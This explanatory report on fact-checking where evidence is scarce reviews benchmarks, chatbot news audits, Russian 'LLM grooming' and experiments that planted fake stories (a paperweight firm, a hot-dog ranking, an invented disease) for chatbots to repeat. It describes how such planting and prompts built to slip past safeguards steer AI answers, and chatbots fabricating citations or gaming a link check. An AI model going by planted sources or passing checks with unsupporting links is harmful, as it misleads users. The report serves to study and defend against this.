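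These results probably overstate how well translation would work for local claims. Ahmad and colleagues translated their test claims from English datasets, so English sources were likely to cover them. Many local politicians have no English Wikipedia article, as Shafayat and colleagues point out, and news coverage has similar regional gaps. An English query may also miss a county notice about Ziwa Water that exists only in Swahili.

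Translation also introduces errors. If the software translates the name Ziwa Water as "Lake Water", the search will use the wrong name. Shafayat and colleagues avoided commercial translation systems because these did not keep a person's gender consistent through a biography. Shen and colleagues found that models trained on evidence in its original languages beat an approach based on machine translation by more than seven F1 points on each of two multilingual sets of claims. The advantage was largest for languages that the software translated poorly.

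Relying on English sources can also make an outsider's account of a place the standard for judging local ones. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) compared Wikipedia pages on 485 well-known people across 19 languages. They translated the summaries of the non-English pages into English and checked them against the English page. English pages checked against themselves typically scored 90% to 100%, but the others scored much lower. Translation errors or real contradictions may explain some of the difference. The rest would be information missing from the English page, which a checker using only English Wikipedia would mark as unsupported.

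A safer system would search in both English and the low-resource language, even when the first search returns plenty of results. It would also keep the original passages beside their translations so that someone who reads the language can check the wording. If the sources disagree, the system should tell the user which language each one came from, because the English source isn't necessarily more reliable.

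### When the judge and the corpus are both weak

Suppose a checker returns "not enough information" for a claim in Wolof. The audit described earlier needs someone who can read the retrieved passages. If no one on the team reads Wolof and the team uses the same weak judge to assess the search, they can't tell whether the search found nothing useful or the judge failed to recognise useful evidence.

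Measuring *r* doesn't solve this, because very different systems can have the same value. The 21% in the opening example came from 50% coverage, a search that works 60% of the time and a judge that works 70% of the time. A corpus with 26% coverage would give the same result if the search and judge each worked 90% of the time. Filling every gap in the corpus would raise *r* to 42% in the first system and 81% in the second, so the team can't know from *r* alone whether new documents are worth the money.

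Using the same translated documents in every language, as AfrIFact does for health, removes differences in coverage between languages, but it can't show how much is missing from a real corpus in any one of them. Another useful check is to translate the retrieved passages into English and run the judge again. If the verdict changes, the judge may have misread the original, or the translation may have changed its meaning.

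The human labels may also be less reliable in some languages. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among AfrIFact's annotators on refuted culture and news claims was 0.99 in Shona but only 0.67 in Igbo. If a model does worse in Igbo, some of its apparent errors may come from disputable labels.

A judge may also fill gaps in the evidence from memory, which tends to be less accurate in these languages. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o about facts from Wikidata, it was wrong 22% of the time for English and 44% for the group of languages with the fewest resources. It rarely declined to answer (fewer than 3% of questions). A verdict in such a language may therefore be correct by luck, or wrong because of the model's memory even if the search worked.

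A team with a small budget could pay speakers of the language to write a hundred claims about local matters and collect passages that confirm or refute them. Counting how many of those passages are already in the corpus would give an estimate of its coverage. The team could then give the passages directly to the judge, and afterward add them to the corpus to test whether the search finds them.

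## Breaking events

Even the English-language web has little evidence about a breaking event for the first few hours or days. Evidence then arrives quickly, whereas a corpus in a low-resource language may stay sparse for years. The right verdict on the same claim can therefore change.

Suppose a social media post blames Ziwa Water for making 30 people ill. An hour later, the only sources online are that post and copies of it, so the right verdict is "not enough information". By evening, a newspaper reports that a clinic has treated 30 people for stomach pains and doesn't know the cause. This confirms the illnesses but not the firm's role. On the third day, the county health office traces the illness to food at a wedding, so a checker can refute the claim. A checker that answered "refuted" in the first hour would have been right only by luck.

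A failed search is stronger evidence against a claim when news outlets have had longer to confirm it. Suppose the claim has a 50% probability of being true before the search, the checker searches only established news outlets, and *f*, the chance of finding apparent support for a false claim, is 2%. If those outlets would confirm a true claim within an hour only 5% of the time, then by the formula for a failed search, finding nothing after an hour lowers the probability to about 49%. If they would confirm it within three days 80% of the time, finding nothing after three days lowers it to about 17%.

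Early support is weak evidence too. If the checker also counts social media posts, it might find apparent support for 90% of true rumours and 60% of false ones, because people repeat both. Finding such posts would then raise the probability that a rumour is true only from 50% to 60%.

### Why a new false claim often has no counter-evidence

Waiting helps only if someone eventually publishes evidence against the claim. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) explains why this often doesn't happen until a fact-checker takes up the case. One example is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Credible sources would probably have reported this if it were true, but nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would spare the sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing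 that it relied on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Later searches could then find their article as counter-evidence.

Some evidence, such as official statistics, can contradict a claim directly. In other cases, the fact-checker must first establish what the claim was based on. For example, one false claim described a Dutch protest over gas extraction as a protest against COVID-19 measures. A correct report of the gas protest refutes the claim only if the checker knows that both describe the same event, which the text alone may not show.

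To find out how common each case is, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checking articles on 100 false claims from the websites PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 claims that text-based systems couldn't handle, such as those about manipulated images, and sorted the other 75 by the main way the fact-checkers had refuted them.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---:|
| Showed that the claim's own source or reasoning did not support it | 35 |
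| Found evidence that contradicted it directly | 20 |
| Traced it to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trusted evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

A system that only looks for passages contradicting the claim could refute at most the 20 claims in the second row. The fact-checkers relied mainly on the absence of sources supporting the claim in only five cases. The exact shares are uncertain, because fact-checkers often combine methods and both websites cover mainly English-speaking countries with good public records. Systems that can trace a post to its origin may also do better than those of 2022.

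Test sets can hide this problem by including evidence that didn't exist when the claim was new. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, a dataset that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google results. For 69.7% of them, an automatic search found leaked evidence, meaning pages that fact-checkers had written or that repeated their findings. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers read the evidence for 100 claims with no detected leak and found leaks in 32. Only 15 of the 100 had any refuting evidence that wasn't leaked.

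A small model trained on this data relied heavily on the leaks. On PolitiFact claims, it scored 59% on those with leaked evidence and 26% on those without. The two groups had different mixes of labels, but removing the leaked evidence from the same claims confirmed that the model depended on it. High scores on old claims may therefore show only that a system can find a fact-checker's answer.

A checker also needs to know when a claim was made and how recent its evidence is. Glockner and colleagues found genuine supporting evidence for five of the 100 claims because those claims had become true after they were first made.

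### The same claims on three dates

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust their verdicts as evidence accumulates. They collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them. About a third of the claims were real, a third fake and a third "ambiguous", their term for "not enough information". One event concerned three Chinese astronauts stranded on a space station. The fake claim cited a leaked bulletin saying the crew had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. The ambiguous one said officials had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to suit television schedules.

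Each model judged every claim three times, first with evidence published at least three days before the event's headline date, then with everything published up to that date, and finally with everything published up to three days after it. Xu and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Classification mode always uses the claim's final label, while inference mode uses the label justified by the evidence available at each date. If no one has yet reported the facts behind a true claim, the correct answer is "real" in classification mode but "ambiguous" in inference mode.

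In inference mode, 3,698 of the 4,392 claims were ambiguous three days before the event. That number fell to 1,598 on the headline date and 1,489 three days later, with nearly all of the drop coming by the day of the event. The dataset uses whole days because web pages often lack exact times, so it can't show how models handle the first few hours of a rumour.

The table shows accuracy for five of the 18 models. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary checker that always answers "ambiguous".

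| Model | Three days before, final label | Three days before, label the evidence justified | Three days after, label the evidence justified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 67% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 83% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 79% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45% | 24% | 69% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 34% | 84% | 34% |

Llama-3.3-70B judged most claims reasonably well once the evidence was available, but three days before the event it usually gave a verdict that the evidence couldn't justify. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B were much more cautious at that stage, but no model was more accurate on the early evidence than the checker that always abstains. Xu and colleagues also report a score that weights the three labels equally. The checker that always abstains would get about 30% on it, while GPT-5.2 did best with 64%.

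They call a model "uncertainty aware" if its early accuracy is much higher in inference mode than in classification mode. This is a poor test by itself, because a checker that always abstained would gain about 51 points, and so would one that judged the available evidence perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B had one of the largest gains, 38 points, but was right on only half the claims after the event, so some of its early caution may have been a general tendency to abstain.

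The benchmark is also tidier than real news. Its evidence consists only of page titles, source names and dates, and a model invented the false claims. The reviewers nevertheless judged that evidence available by the headline date could refute 1,390 of the 1,451 false claims. A headline is unlikely to contradict an invented leaked bulletin, so some of these labels may treat a lack of support as a refutation.

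### How chatbots handle the day's news

Commercial chatbots can search the web and have become good at finding new reports. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six of them from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, they generated 25 multiple-choice questions from the latest stories on each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots gave 12,600 answers to the 2,100 questions. Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the much smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

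These figures are higher than users should expect, because the chatbots chose each answer from five options. On one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when they had to answer in their own words. The BBC had already published every answer, so the main test also couldn't show whether a chatbot would abstain before the first report appeared.

Most mistakes came from the search. Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 errors and attributed 39% to a failure to find relevant content and 33% to the use of a page on the same topic with different details. All three agreed on only 55% of the errors, so the split is approximate. A comparison of chatbots with and without web search supports the general finding. They answered 89% to 97% of the US and Canadian questions correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it, when guessing would give 20%.

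Suzgun and colleagues tested four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, and found that their accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a mistake. The researchers changed one detail in each of 100 questions, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation, and added the option "Insufficient information to answer".

| Chatbot | Flagged the false detail | Gave the correct final answer |
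|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The researchers conclude that Grok often found the right facts without noticing the false detail. But they also say that the correct final answer is to abstain. If they scored it that way, Grok may have chosen "insufficient information" because its search failed to confirm the details, while Claude may have noticed the mistake and then picked the option that matched the real story. The test covered four days of English-language news, and the errors deliberately added to its questions may differ from the ones users make.

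Chatbots can also deny a true premise. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that any reports the user had seen probably came from misinformation. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had no training data from after September 2024, so the raid's absence from that data was not evidence that the raid hadn't happened.

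*Wired* called such answers expected behaviour for models with old training data. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days after the attack, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so they infer that the software had failed to start a search the first time. Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching is slow and expensive. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one repeated question, and far more had been published about the attack by 5 January. Perplexity told *Wired* that its own error occurred because its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power.

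A chatbot should search whenever a question might concern a recent event. If it can't search, it should say when its knowledge ends and decline to judge the question's premise.

### Before and after a fact-check

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested chatbots when counter-evidence is scarcest. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. In August, they reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. Several of the 39 involved more than one model. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

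Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned images or videos. For example, Grok misidentified a clip of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Text searches are poorly suited to such cases because they may find genuine reports of an attack without showing where the clip came from.

Publishing a fact-check often helped. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected itself, and some models cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other answers. But two Gemini models still called an AI-generated image of Earth real. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said that he wasn't the mayor of New York.

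Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. The first objection is reasonable, although one of the three Gemini models was from the newest generation. The retest is less convincing because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact-checks were already online. It shows that Gemini could handle the claims once the fact-checks were available, but not that it could have done so before. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer channel, and said that links to social media posts were a poor substitute for the image and video files themselves.

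### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat those claims. It also markets data on false claims to AI developers as a safeguard, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

NewsGuard's best-known audit, from August 2025, covered ten chatbots and, according to TechBriefly (2025), used ten false claims. For each claim, NewsGuard wrote a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). That makes 300 answers, two-thirds of them to prompts that pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood.

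NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results with those of August 2024. The table adds figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covered eleven chatbots. For the two August audits, the last column is the remainder.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
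| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Non-responses had disappeared by August 2025. NewsGuard attributes this to chatbots with web search, which stopped declining questions and began to rely on bad sources. But of the 31 percentage points that had been non-responses, a net 17 went to false claims and 14 to correct debunks. Among answered questions, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the headline suggests.

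NewsGuard's July audit counted non-responses as failures. By that definition, the fail rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year, although NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that it had doubled. Whether a non-response is a failure depends on the evidence available. The claims in the audit were provably false, so a good chatbot could have debunked them, but an explicit abstention would have been the right answer to an unsettled rumour.

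The rates also vary widely from month to month. The combined fail rate dropped from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, and then the rate of repeated falsehoods rose from 20% in July to 35% in August. Each audit tests only ten claims, so a single false claim that every chatbot repeats on every prompt adds ten percentage points to the rate. A comparison of two Augusts is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

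NewsGuard moved to quarterly audits in 2026. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) describes another test of eleven chatbots on ten claims, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

A joint test with the American broadcaster NPR that August had more favourable results. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how the testers asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly rejected the false stories. The AI summaries in search results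 did worse but still rejected most of them. The questions and the set of chatbots differed from those in the quarterly audits, so the result doesn't prove that chatbots had improved since January.

### Data voids and planted stories

Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat planted stories. Much of the argument concerns data voids, a term that Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined in May 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The later edition adds that most voids can be harmless until something, such as breaking news, makes many people search for the same term. Manipulators may then publish material before reliable sources do.

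NewsGuard argues that Russia is deliberately filling the web with false stories so that AI systems will absorb them, a tactic called LLM grooming (Sadeghi, 2025, *AI and Data Voids*). The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites based in Moscow, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. Several reported as fact the network's story about the death of a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen in Ukraine, though the Danish military said it had no such instructor. Sadeghi also quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, who said in Moscow that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

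*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates and attributed the cases it did find to a shortage of reliable pages. On 22 April 2025, the researchers gave 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked falsehoods to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. They ran each prompt on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, producing 416 answers.

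Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Those 34 answers all came from NewsGuard's prompts and the obscure ones, not the three prompts on widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across every kind of prompt. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they can't find anything better.

The averages hide large differences between chatbots. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so roughly two in five of its answers to the ten narrower prompts included one. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support, so most of the false answers must have another explanation. The researchers can't rule out that the models made up some of these answers, but think it unlikely because several chatbots supported the same claims.

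Their main argument against grooming isn't decisive either. Someone trying to influence chatbots would have the best chance on subjects with few reliable pages, so both explanations predict that planted stories will surface mostly there. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk and doesn't concentrate on neglected subjects. This suggests that the network isn't targeting particular voids, but its articles may still fill them.

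Sadeghi largely agrees. She reports that chatbots do well on heavily covered events, such as the massacre in Bucha, and fail where coverage is poor. The two sides differ mainly over how often chatbots fail and whether to blame the people who plant the stories or the lack of good sources. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones meant to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They used five of NewsGuard's prompts but different chatbots and coding rules, so the gap between 5% and a third has several possible causes.

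The wording of a prompt can affect which sources a chatbot cites. In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of a panel in Washington, Joseph Bodnar describes tests in which chatbots cited Russian state sources more often as the prompts became more biased. The web hadn't changed between those prompts, so neither the number of planted pages nor the lack of reliable ones can explain the increase.

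A chatbot may repeat a planted story because the model learned it in training or because the chatbot found it in a live search. Testing the same chatbot with search switched off would help to tell these apart. The audits by NewsGuard and by Alyukov and colleagues don't report such a test, and a Pravda link in an answer is evidence only that the chatbot found the story through search.

The remedy depends on how false stories reach a chatbot. Blocking known Pravda sites can keep them out of live searches, but it won't remove anything a model has already learned, and the same stories may still get in through other sites. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other unreliable pages. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass warnings about data voids on to chatbots and work with news organisations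 to fill the gaps in advance. Full Fact's results give some support to filling the gaps, since several models corrected their answers once a reliable article existed.

While a story is breaking, a checker can look at where it began instead of counting the pages that carry it. If 150 sites republish one post about Ziwa Water, the checker still has only one source. It should return "not enough information" until someone with independent knowledge confirms or refutes the story, and give the time of its last search so the user knows when to check again.

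## New organisations, and citations that prove little

A new organisation may go for months or years with no coverage except its own, whereas a breaking story usually attracts independent reporters within days. An assistant that answers questions about a new organisation therefore has to cite what the organisation publishes about itself, and the answer can be wrong even if every citation is accurate.

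### What an attribution check leaves out

A citation passes an attribution check only if the cited page exists, is the one the citation describes, and supports every part of the claim. If the page exists but the checker can't open it, the check is inconclusive.

Checking that a cited page exists and contains the claim doesn't show whether the page is reliable, whether its publisher is independent of the subject, or whether it was copied from another page. Suppose the assistant claims that Ziwa Water employs 40 people, and cites the firm's press release and an article on a local business site. Both links work and both pages give the number, so both citations pass. But the site's editor pasted in the press release under a new headline, so the firm is the only source for the number.

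Even the claim about fines could pass. The firm could add "We have never been fined" to its website for the assistant to cite, but a firm that had been fined could add the same sentence.

As a rough calculation, suppose the claim about the 40 employees starts with a 50% probability of being true. A firm with 40 employees would publish that number 80% of the time, and a smaller firm that wanted to look bigger would publish it 40% of the time. The press release is then twice as likely if the claim is true, which raises the claim's probability to 67%. The article adds nothing, because the editor would have pasted in the press release whether or not it was accurate. A checker that treats the article as independent evidence will double the odds again and arrive at 80%. With ten such copies, it would exceed 99.9%. Now suppose a labour inspector's report would give the number 80% of the time if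 it were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong. The report would raise the probability from 67% to 97%.

### An invented paperweight company

In three experiments, people invented a subject, published everything there was to read about it, and then asked AI systems about it. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) gives the most detailed account. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells software for search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting websites to appear prominently in search results. Ahrefs also sells a tool that tracks what AI systems tell people about a brand, so it gains if brands worry about what these systems say.

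Makosiewicz made up a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei, a name he chose because it returned no Google results. He built its website with AI in about an hour and asked eight AI products 56 questions. Many assumed something false, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

For a second round, Makosiewicz added a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) to the firm's website, denying, among other things, that it had ever been acquired. He also planted three stories elsewhere. A blog post described 23 "master artisans" in Nova City, California, a place that doesn't exist. On the discussion site Reddit, a supposed insider named the founder as Robert Martinez and put the workshop in Seattle. The third, on the blogging site Medium, looked like an investigation. It debunked the more obvious lies, then added new ones, including a founder called Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse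 in Portland. Makosiewicz then asked the same 56 questions again and graded the answers himself.

| System | Before the planted stories | After the planted stories |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking | Answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly | Cited the firm's FAQ in 84% of answers and repeated planted details in under 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's AI Mode | Often refused to treat the firm as real | Repeated the Medium and Reddit stories |
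| Perplexity | Failed about 40% of questions, confusing the firm with the phone maker Xiaomi | Repeated planted details as fact |
| Grok 4 | Mixed correct answers with inventions | Repeated planted details as fact |
| Copilot | Coped with neutral questions but accepted false premises | Blended all three stories |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Said that the brand didn't exist | Said that the brand didn't exist |

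Makosiewicz calls Perplexity and Grok "fully manipulated", but he also reports that 37% to 39% of answers from models such as Gemini and Perplexity contained planted details. He published the FAQ and the planted stories at the same time, so the results can't show what effect either would have had alone.

Roger Montti of *Search Engine Journal* criticised the experiment, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. He counted 49 of the 56 questions as leading. He also objected that the FAQ mostly declined to give details while the planted stories supplied them, and that none of the four sources had any standing that made it more credible than the others. In his view, the experiment therefore didn't test whether AI systems prefer lies to the truth.

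Montti is right that an imaginary firm has no true number of employees, so for many questions the experiment shows only which page a system follows. But some answers were still wrong. Grok described Xarumei as "a legitimate small business". The planted stories also disagreed about who had founded it, and a careful answer would have mentioned the disagreement.

The grading also gave credit for trusting the firm's own website. When Makosiewicz asked about a rumoured lawsuit, ChatGPT replied that, according to the FAQ, the claim was false. He presents this as the right behaviour, but a real firm facing a lawsuit could publish the same denial. With links attached, both this answer and Gemini's answer that the firm was in Portland would pass an attribution check.

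Claude repeated none of the planted details, but it never used the website. It said the brand didn't exist, which was correct in this case, but saying the same about Ziwa Water after failing to reach the firm's website would be premise denial.

### A hot-dog championship and a disease

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the main passage of Germain's BBC report. Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews (the AI answers above its search results) and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, while Claude "wasn't fooled". Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a line to the article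 saying it was not satire, the systems seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

Schneier blames training data in his title, but companies don't normally retrain a model overnight, so the systems almost certainly found the article by searching. The article had little competition. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Google's data on searches for the topic were a flat line.

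Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* then tried to take the title with an article that ranked herself first, but the AI still named Germain as champion. In the Scientific American podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guesses that more pages mentioned his story by then, including the BBC report in which he had explained that it was false. Fortune (2024) relays a report that Google's AI, after recommending putting glue on pizza, later gave the same advice again and cited an article about the original mistake. In both cases, the AI may have treated a page exposing a falsehood as support for it. But a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok that described Germain's article as deliberately fake and mentioned the press coverage.

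The third invention was bixonimania, a disease of sore eyes and discoloured eyelids supposedly caused by the blue light of screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made it up and, in early 2024, published two blog posts on Medium and two preprints (research papers that haven't been peer reviewed) about it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was made up.

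Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's report for *Nature*. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some prompts named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots suggested bixonimania after ruling out everything else. Neither article names a chatbot that rejected the disease.

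The hoax then entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, cited one of the preprints. The journal has since retracted the paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes the peer-reviewed citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. A chatbot could then have cited a medical journal for a condition her team had invented.

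All three experiments show that some systems will repeat a fabrication that appears on only a few pages, but they don't show how often this happens. Makosiewicz asked many questions, but all of them concerned one firm, so a system that never opened the firm's website would give much the same answer every time. The accounts of the other two don't say how many prompts were used.

A few refusals are even weaker evidence. A system that repeats a false story half the time has a one-in-eight chance of rejecting it three times in a row. Claude may have rejected the hot-dog story because it judged the page unreliable, or because it never found the page.

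### Fabricated links and unsupported claims

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* measured how often models cite pages that, unlike the planted ones, don't exist. It tested every link, about 23,000 in total, in the answers of ten models with web search to 100 research questions. It counted a link as fabricated if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of the page. Depending on the model, 3% to 13% of the links were fabricated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report, had the highest rate and gave 113 links per question. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date.

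The definition also works better for well-known subjects than for obscure ones. The archive misses many pages, and it could easily miss a press release from a two-month-old firm like Ziwa Water. If the firm then took the release down, an accurate citation of it would count as fabricated. The researchers describe their rates as conservative, mainly because they excluded links to sites that might have been blocking automated visitors, but they acknowledge that gaps in the archive push the rates up.

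The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 a tool for testing links, and let the models correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to under 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, but when the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, most were live or blocked. Because the tool tests only the link, a model can pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim.

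Onweller and colleagues did test whether cited pages supported the claims, and often found that pages behind working links did not. They also varied how much two of their models could search. With a limit of two tool calls (searches and similar actions), about 80% of each model's citations passed the "Fact Check" step. With a limit of 150, 58% passed for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

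Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but the way they matched citations to sentences may explain part of it. When a citation came at the end of a passage, their software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. If more searching led to longer reports with more uncited commentary, the failure rate would have risen even if every citation supported the sentence next to it.

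### Whether errors rise as sources become scarce

Neither study shows whether models cite worse when less has been written on a subject, because neither recorded how many sources existed for each question. Onweller and colleagues changed how much the models searched, but the same pages were available on the web at two calls as at 150.

The study of fabricated links compares 32 academic and professional fields, using three models. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Specialised fields tended to do worse, perhaps because they have fewer sources, but healthcare and medicine, which has one of the largest literatures of any field, had the third-highest rate, at 10.8%. These percentages include both fabricated links and links to real pages that have since disappeared.

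The planting experiments have a similar gap. Nobody planted an equally bold lie about an established company to see whether the systems would reject it. Notopoulos came closest, by accident, because her page had to compete with others. It lost to another page, but that page was also false.

The most direct evidence comes from Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on three mental disorders, each with at least 20 references, and then searched for all 176 references it gave. GPT-4o had invented 6% of the references on major depression, which has a huge literature, 28% on binge eating disorder, and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three.

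The gap between depression and the other two disorders is large, but the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the literature shrinks. In the reviews of digital treatments, GPT-4o invented 46% of the references on binge eating disorder and 24% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, although the second subject has fewer trials. The study had only one review for each combination of disorder and review type, so a single bad review could have produced much of the pattern. The researchers chose not to supply retrieved documents, so the results probably reflect the model's memory more than its use of sources.

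The quota of 20 references may have led GPT-4o to invent more references. Only about a dozen trials had tested digital treatments for binge eating disorder. GPT-4o could have filled the list with related work, but a model is more likely to invent references when asked for more than a narrow subject has.

GPT-4o gave 33 of the invented references a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A tool that tests only whether links work would have passed all 21, so an attribution check must also confirm that the linked page matches the citation.

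A proper test of scarcity would use a closed collection of documents. Researchers could ask the same questions when the collection contains twenty, five, one and no relevant documents, and count the fabricated and unsupported citations at each level. They would have to let the model abstain, and they couldn't require a minimum number of references. They could also add copies of a single document to see whether repetition alone makes the model more confident.

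### Counting origins, labelling them and consulting registers

None of these experiments tested a remedy for citations that all lead back to one source, so the case for the remedies below rests on reasoning about how they would have worked.

A checker could count origins instead of pages by grouping pages that share wording, credit the same source or repeat the same unusual mistake, and counting each group once. Germain's article and the posts that repeated it would form one group, and the bixonimania preprints and the journal paper would form another. The checker would also have to record whether each page endorses the claim or reports it as false. Otherwise, every article that debunks a story would count as support for it.

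Deliberate deception makes grouping harder. Makosiewicz wrote all his planted stories to look unrelated. A rule requiring two sources that agree would have rejected both founders, Martinez and Lawson, because the stories contradicted each other. But the Reddit and Medium stories both included a version of the pricing error tale, which the rule might have accepted.

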